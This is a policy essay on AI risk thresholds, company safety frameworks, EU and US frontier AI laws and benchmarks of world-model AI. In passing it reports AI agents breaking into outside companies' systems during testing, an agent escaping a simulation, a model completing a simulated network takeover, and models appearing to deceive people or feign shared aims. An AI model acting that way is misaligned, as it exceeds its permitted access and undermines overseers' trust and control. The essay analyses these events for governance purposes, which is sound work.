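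| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of attack | Guesses |
| Success rate of extra ransomware attempts against large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's result on the simulated network, which may not match real attacks |
| Harm that remains if only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of the harm from public access, depending on the attacker's skill | Guesses |

On these figures, publishing the model's weights would double the damage to about $136 billion a year, and limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare the results with $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in some state laws. To get below that threshold, a company's safeguards would have to remove all but about 1.5% of the exposure from public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident, while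 the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

The total is also a weak indicator of the ability that the test measures. Nearly three quarters of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, and a model that never completed a takeover would still score $49.9 billion. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI as well. If that use cancelled out the increase in common crime, about $18 billion would remain. The estimated success rate of attacks on large companies would be 8.4% instead of 60% if it were calculated by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage.

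Anterola and colleagues justify their threshold on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the takeover, so the first success marks a new kind of ability. They don't rely on the dollar figure. Their reason for taking precautions is sensible, but Koessler and colleagues had recommended deriving thresholds from a limit on risk, and this one isn't derived that way. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a threshold.

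They had more success with AI that speeds up AI research, where they measure the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. A company would cross this threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for three months. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, and Anthropic's to a doubling over a year. If "several" means three, both add one extra year of progress:

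(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year.

On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to the release of Mythos Preview, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That was about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4, still some way short of the fivefold threshold. These inputs are measured, except for the multiple of five, which was chosen. The drawback is that a company can measure the acceleration only after it has a model that could speed up the next round of research.

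### Computing power as an early filter

All these tests need a finished or partly trained model. A regulator who wants to know in advance which projects to watch has to use something else, and the usual choice is the amount of computing power used in training. A common rule of thumb is that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens make up its training text. A company that plans to train 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens will need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It knows this before it starts, because it has to arrange for the chips. More training compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

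Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods have allowed small models to outperform much larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model in ways that add little to its training compute, such as connecting it to other software. A fixed compute threshold may therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

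Koessler and colleagues agree that compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models should get closer examination and some basic security, and would base release decisions on capability tests. The burden on a harmless model caught by mistake would then be small, as it is under the registration duties that Casper and colleagues defend. But the filter would still miss a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold, which was Newsom's worry about SB 1047, and that model might never be tested.

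### How companies' commitments have held up

Companies first published policies of this kind in late 2023. Anthropic based its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI's first policy allowed the company to release a model only if its risk rating, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, usually called safety frameworks.

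Karnofsky saw these documents as prototypes for regulation. Companies would try tests and safeguards, outside auditors would begin to check them, and after perhaps two years governments could make the practical ones compulsory. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) urged companies to release early versions and improve them, as they do with their products.

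The frameworks have sometimes led companies to act. In May 2025, Anthropic took the precaution of treating Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyberattacks, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold at that point, so Mythos Preview's stronger result on the simulated network triggered no requirements, but Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway. A company can evidently be careful without a threshold, but outsiders could not have used Anthropic's framework to predict that it would restrict access.

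The wording of a threshold can also leave its meaning up to the company. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to models that "significantly help" capable groups. Anterola and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, many models already do this if the words are read literally. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, reasoning that the literal reading missed the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. That judgement may well have been right, but when a company can reinterpret a threshold after seeing the results, the threshold no longer determines in advance which models cross it.

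*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, and their conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write one of the frameworks.

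Some of the frameworks' weakest parts are the ones an if-then rule depends on. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. No company scored above 50% on its commitment to stop development if safeguards fell short. For example, xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances. Several companies also allowed themselves to take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk.

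Some companies weakened their frameworks between versions. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and later changed this to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

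In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause on its own. Stelling and colleagues note that, unlike the other two companies, it published a long explanation. Anthropic now calls safety "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. This is at least partly right, since if one company stops while its rivals continue, someone else will still build the dangerous model, perhaps a less careful developer. Karnofsky foresaw this problem and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for it. He also wrote that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low, and that AI developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence for that view, since the company with the highest-scoring framework concluded that it could not promise to stop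 alone.

The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the framework's critical level, but didn't address withdrawing models already in use. Even a firm promise like this covers only what the tests measure, so a framework that measured only dangerous abilities could miss problems in how a model behaves, such as deceiving its users.

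### Too speculative or too permissive

People who want evidence of actual harm can object that, although a test result is a fact, it matters only because of a threat scenario that someone has imagined. This is clearest for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed how often sophisticated attackers would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill, so nobody can check a model of the risk against experience. If the scenario is wrong, a company may spend heavily on safeguards against something that was never going to happen.

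An if-then rule limits the damage from such a mistake. Until a model crosses the threshold, the company mainly has to pay for testing, whereas a rule triggered by possible harm could delay every model. The objection is stronger once a model has crossed the threshold, because the safeguards may then keep it from people who would use it well, and a test of dangerous ability doesn't measure what those people lose.

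Imagined scenarios can also miss risks. Nine of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, although he expects some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft, to help against many of them. He also thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may have to deal with as they appear. Ziosi and colleagues find capability thresholds a poor fit for discrimination and other rights violations, because a test of what a model can do may not reveal them.

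Critics who are more worried about catastrophe think the approach allows too much. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine what conditions for a pause a cautious person would have written in 2020. These might have included AI systems appearing to deceive people or pretending to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done both, so companies should pause now. Nobody had agreed to these conditions, and it is easy in hindsight to pick ones that have already been met. But the exercise shows how people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write thresholds down early and make them hard to change.

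Another critic on LessWrong, responding to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". If-then commitments do let companies build more capable models until a test result requires them to stop. This is safe only if the test gives enough warning, and Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. The usual answer is to add a safety margin, but its value depends on what the test measures. Between February and April 2026, the number of complete takeovers by Anthropic's best model rose from none in ten attempts to six in ten. A company watching only for the first complete takeover would have had no warning. The average number of steps completed was a better signal, rising from 11 of 32 in November 2025 to 16 in February and 22 in April.

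## What laws and bills actually target

The European Union and several American states have turned parts of AI companies' safety policies into law, and members of Congress are trying to do the same. A company can't rewrite a statute when a rival gets ahead, as it can its own thresholds. Most of these laws apply based on something easier to check than a dangerous ability, such as what a product is for or how much computing power went into a model, and then require the company to look for the danger. Hardly any apply only after an AI system has hurt someone, and hardly any name a dangerous ability and set out what a company must do once a test finds it.

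### Europe's list of risky uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for uses and for general-purpose models. It bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk. An annex lists eight areas of high-risk use, including critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing and the courts. Before a company sells a system for one of these uses, it must assess the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

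The intended use triggers these duties. A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants has to meet them even if nobody has shown that the program treats applicants unfairly. It can avoid them if the system does only a minor task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. People who want to regulate uses often also want evidence of harm first, but the Act regulates uses without requiring that evidence. But when the European Commission, the EU's executive, extends the list, it must consider how far a use has already caused harm. Documented concern about likely harm also counts.

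Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For the uses listed in the annex, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

### High-impact capabilities and 10²⁵ operations

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The risk must come specifically from high-impact capabilities, a standard that moves with the most advanced models, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. A model can therefore qualify before it has caused any harm.

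The Commission can use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. But the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so in practice classification depends mostly on compute. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins.

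The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, as advocates of precaution would like. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This partly addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models.

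The EU AI Act requires a company with a systemic-risk model to test it, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify which test results are cause for concern.

### The Code of Practice and the power to withdraw a model

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or find another way to comply. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, refused to sign.

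The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The evidence for these four risks is very uneven. Criminals and governments have already used AI in cyberattacks, while nobody has observed a permanent loss of control. The Code still requires the same procedure for all four. A signatory chooses its own levels of risk, defined by measurable capabilities and including at least one level its model hasn't reached, and decides in advance which safeguards each level needs. It leaves a safety margin and sends the Commission a report on the model before release. This is close to Karnofsky's if-then commitments, except that a regulator can examine the result.

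Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can request safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

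These powers don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because the Commission can act before an injury occurs, but companies don't need its permission to release a model.

### Does the Act leave research alone?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The second exemption became important in 2026, when agents broke into outside computer systems while leading companies were testing them. If the exemption covers those tests, the break-ins may not have violated the Act.

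The argument that the EU AI Act exempts tests of unreleased models rests on its plain wording. Article 2 describes exactly this kind of testing, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether the test goes well. The duties to report incidents and secure the model fall on providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes prototypes used before release. Many of the tests also take place in the United States, which makes it harder to argue that a company has put an unreleased system into service in the EU.

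The opposing argument relies on a limit in the same article: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." An agent that has reached another company's servers is in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company whose agent accidentally escapes from a simulation didn't set out to run such a trial. To use this limit, the Commission would have to argue that the actual conditions matter regardless of what the company intended.

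It would have an easier case if the agent ran on a model already available to customers, because the provider's duties apply to a released model even during further testing. A company may also be using an unreleased model for its own work instead of testing it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, excuses purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A break-in could easily affect those rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't create a duty on their own.

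The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that arise from "development". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. After a release, the Commission could therefore examine how the provider had contained the model during training. That would give providers a reason to be careful before release, but it wouldn't let the Commission intervene during a dangerous test of a model that never reaches the market.

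The exemption probably covers an accident with an unreleased model, but probably doesn't protect a company testing a model already on sale. No court has settled either point.

The exemption comes closer than any American frontier law to LeCun's position that governments should not regulate research and development. The usual reason for leaving research alone is that its failures stay in the laboratory. That reasoning also underlies the limit on real-world testing, but it does not apply to an agent that breaks into someone else's computers. A duty to contain agents during tests and report escapes would address this problem while leaving researchers free to choose what they study and how they design a model.

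### From a veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The experts he had enlisted after the veto published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The report drew on the history of the internet, tobacco and energy, where companies or researchers had often known about dangers before the public did. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that whistleblowers and outside testers have legal protection, and that the state collect incident reports. It also advised legislators not to rely on compute alone when deciding which models to cover.

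In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, California Governor Newsom called the report a roadmap for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively". SB 53 requires a company to publish how it assesses risk and then follow what it published, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This change let the state act on a potential danger without first deciding how much risk was unreasonable.

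SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom objected to relying on compute when he vetoed an earlier bill, but the law he signed also relies on it, mainly to impose disclosure duties. The law also directs a state department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025).

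A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and no official can stop a release.

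SB 53 bases its duties on potential harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

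The reporting rule is tied much more closely to actual harm. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped from a test and stole data without hurting anyone, the company would have to report it only in special circumstances, such as when the agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agency could miss some of the most useful early warnings under this definition.

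### New York and California's laws of 2026

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on changes modelled on SB 53. The amended law drops that ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and a new state office will oversee them. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

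CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the broad outlines of frontier regulation are becoming clearer but that governments still disagree about definitions and scope. For example, Europe and California set different compute thresholds. A model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train would use more than three times Europe's threshold but fall well under California's. If its developer's fine-tuning added no more than a few per cent to that total, it would face Europe's strictest rules for general-purpose models but none of the rules in California's SB 53.

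California added two laws in September 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, "independent verification organizations" to assess the potential risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers. Neither law has a kill switch. Companies largely judge themselves under SB 53, and both new laws address that weakness by building up a profession of outside assessors, which takes time.

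*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom went further in September, issuing an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training onwards and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would directly restrict research to prevent a harm that hasn't happened.

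None of this is law yet. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July 2026. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The bill as introduced remains the fullest official statement of its sponsors' aims.

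The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. But it would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was injured, so a model's escape from a test could be reportable as soon as it happened.

It also sets textbooks and web search as the baseline for marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company could not excuse its model's answers by pointing out that an older AI model gives them too.

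Larger developers would have more duties. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising very little. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess them continuously.

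The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As an invented example, suppose a model promises $30 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, and fail if it were 5%, or $50 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that for some of these dangers, nobody can tell whether the chance is 1% or 5%. The bill lets verifiers propose their own methods, subject to Commerce Department approval.

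The official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the Act. SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would likewise have excluded dangerous models that were cheaper to train.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary may suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation.

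The Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, which is the approach LeCun prefers, while the federal government would regulate the technology itself.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add requirements on containing models after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July. He was trying to revise a rule about potential catastrophe in response to a smaller harm that had already occurred.

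### Other federal proposals

On the day Trahan released her summary, three other House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger protections. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among the three, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. That would put more of the burden of proof on developers, but how much is unclear without bill text.

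Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft that would give developers a duty of care, which would legally require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Dozens of groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

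Another proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill that would go further and ban the development of superintelligence, LaCasse reports.

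The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it shared with a few companies in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration has not published it. So outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what evidence would lead officials to object to a model.

### The laws side by side

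The table shows what each law or proposal requires, with its status in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Evidence required | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (enacted; Commission proposed a delay) | Intended use | Manage risks and provide for human oversight before sale | None about the particular system | Yes, authorities can order a product off the market |
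| EU AI Act, systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | A compute figure starts the duties; a serious concern after an evaluation justifies a request for safeguards | Yes, the Commission can request restriction or withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None that the model is dangerous | No |
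| RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | None that the model is dangerous | No |
| SB 813 (enacted; 2028 deadline) | New frontier models | State designates independent assessors | Assessors examine potential risks | No |
| AB 1405 (enacted; 2029 deadline) | Sale of AI audits | Auditors must register | None about any model | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (in House committees; revision announced) | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for larger developers | Frameworks, audits and independent verification | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a final order | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time |
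| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | Frontier AI | Frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Serious and immediate danger for emergency action | Yes, in an emergency |
| Senate draft (no text by mid-September) | Most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Undecided | Yes, subject to challenge in court |

### Which position each law resembles

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and its exemption for research come closest to LeCun's position. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models before anyone has built a product on them, so it only partly follows his position. None of the frontier laws fits the view that governments should wait for actual harm. That view has most clearly influenced SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and the decision to require disclosure before anything more restrictive.

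SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. These rules are mildly precautionary, but they can also satisfy people who want better evidence. SB 813 and AB 1405 extend this approach by providing for qualified people to check the companies' evidence. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest of all the texts to rules triggered by tested capabilities. The American laws require large developers to state capability thresholds but let the companies decide what those thresholds are.

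The FRONTIER Act combines these process rules with a power to stop a model before it does harm, and the SAFE AI outline has a similar mix. The Senate draft is more precautionary if its power to block a release doesn't depend on an emergency. Newsom's proposed cap on self-improvement goes further still because it would limit what companies may develop.

The FRONTIER Act also places a burden of proof on both the developer and the government. To satisfy its verifier, a very large developer needs evidence that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary can suspend the model only with evidence that catastrophe is imminent. If neither can produce convincing evidence, the verifier can report a deficiency, but the model may stay in use.

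## Is animal-like learning the right measure of danger?

LeCun compares AI systems with animals, but none of these laws and bills does. Anyone who uses his comparison to set policy assumes that a system that learns less well than a cat can't do grave harm. That assumption could be wrong even if he is right about what present AI lacks.

Nobody can run a test for "cat-level" AI. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces remarks from February 2024 in which LeCun multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by about 2,000 connections each to get 1.6 trillion connections. He said the largest language models had about as many parameters, so "maybe we are at the size of a cat", and concluded that AI must be missing something other than size. Language Log objected that a connection between living cells is far more complicated than a single number in a model. Researchers have separately tested AI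 on most of the abilities LeCun credits to cats, such as memory, planning and a grasp of the physical world, and on two others he often mentions, learning from few examples and physical action.

### Balls that pass through bricks

Intuitive physics is the everyday sense that objects still exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and can't pass through one another. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tests models on it with 1,416 computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each. The scenes come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is normal when the path is clear but impossible when the brick is there, so a model can't pass by learning that some movements look odd.

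Bordes and colleagues asked language models that accept video whether the events in a video were plausible. For models that predict video, they measured how far each prediction was from what happened next, on the theory that an impossible event should be harder to predict. Psychologists use a similar method with babies, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the older, simpler IntPhys test and on a part of IntPhys 2 whose answers Meta keeps secret. Guessing would score 50%.

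| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, secret part |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (Meta) | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | not given | 53.2% |
| People | not given | 92.4% |

The secret part has 344 videos, so someone flipping a coin could easily score anywhere from 45% to 55%. The best models' scores were therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. The people had seen only ten example videos beforehand, all normal.

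V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 follow the design LeCun proposes as the replacement for language models, so the result counts against existing versions of his alternative as much as against its rivals. Scores from 2026 are a little higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of several video models, and every model scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. The language models in the table date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are too old to describe the models on sale in December 2026.

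An experiment by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (November 2026), *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, casts doubt on the method itself. They simulated a ball above either a solid platform or an opening, which then stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, in both settings, so it was higher for a ball that landed normally on a platform than for one that fell through it. A cut-off above which an event counted as impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal videos.

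So LeCun is right that the video models researchers have tested are poor at this. But Bordes and colleagues compared the models with people, so we can't tell from their results how a cat would do.

### A robot arm with a world model

Robots make it easier to study planning and physical action together. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version of the model that controls a robot arm after training on more than a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick things up in places it had no recordings of if people gave it intermediate goals. It was slow, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), though a comparable system that predicted every pixel took about four minutes.

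Meta's successor came out in October 2026. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The arm gets one photograph of the finished task and no intermediate goals. It plans with its world model, much as LeCun proposes, choosing the movements whose predicted result is closest to the photograph and planning again after each movement. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it somewhere else in 27%. π0.5, a rival system that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at that last task but never lifted an object when told to, perhaps because the word "lift" was rare in its training data.

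These results are modest for a robot arm at a table, and a cat would do better at nearly all such tasks. But the failures shrink predictably as training computation grows. In simulation, models could steer the arm once training passed about 10²⁰ operations, began to get around obstacles at about 10²¹, and could push an object towards a target only at about 10²². Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the smaller models' prediction errors, and it closely forecast the larger models' errors. The curve also suggests that the current method can't reduce errors much further without more or better data, although training the model to predict further ahead lowered the minimum error.

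RoboJEPA scores a plan only by how close it comes to the photograph, without the guardrail objectives that LeCun proposes. Its largest training run took 9.5 × 10²² operations, not counting the training of the vision model it builds on, which is about a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's. If this line of research produces machines that learn like animals, the first of them could fall well below the compute thresholds in current law.

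### Few examples and short memories

People still learn from far less experience than machines. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that most babies don't understand at six months that unsupported objects fall, but do by ten months, partly from throwing toys off their highchairs. He also says that a teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. V-JEPA 2 trained on 62 hours of robot data, but only after training on a million hours of video.

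Driverless cars show what a machine can do despite learning slowly. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A teenager who had just started driving would probably have stopped for the police. LeCun predicts this pattern of doing very well in common situations and then failing in a rare one.

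Memory is the ability with the least evidence. IntPhys 2 tests it over a few seconds by making the model keep track of objects that pass out of sight. In the test by Bordes and colleagues, the language models didn't get the practice round that people did because they couldn't take in ten videos at once. Each processing step in RoboJEPA can use information from at most eight moments. These facts provide little evidence about an agent that keeps written notes and works on software for days.

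### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the search. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how AI had proved a weaker statement a month earlier, which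 human experts then worked through.

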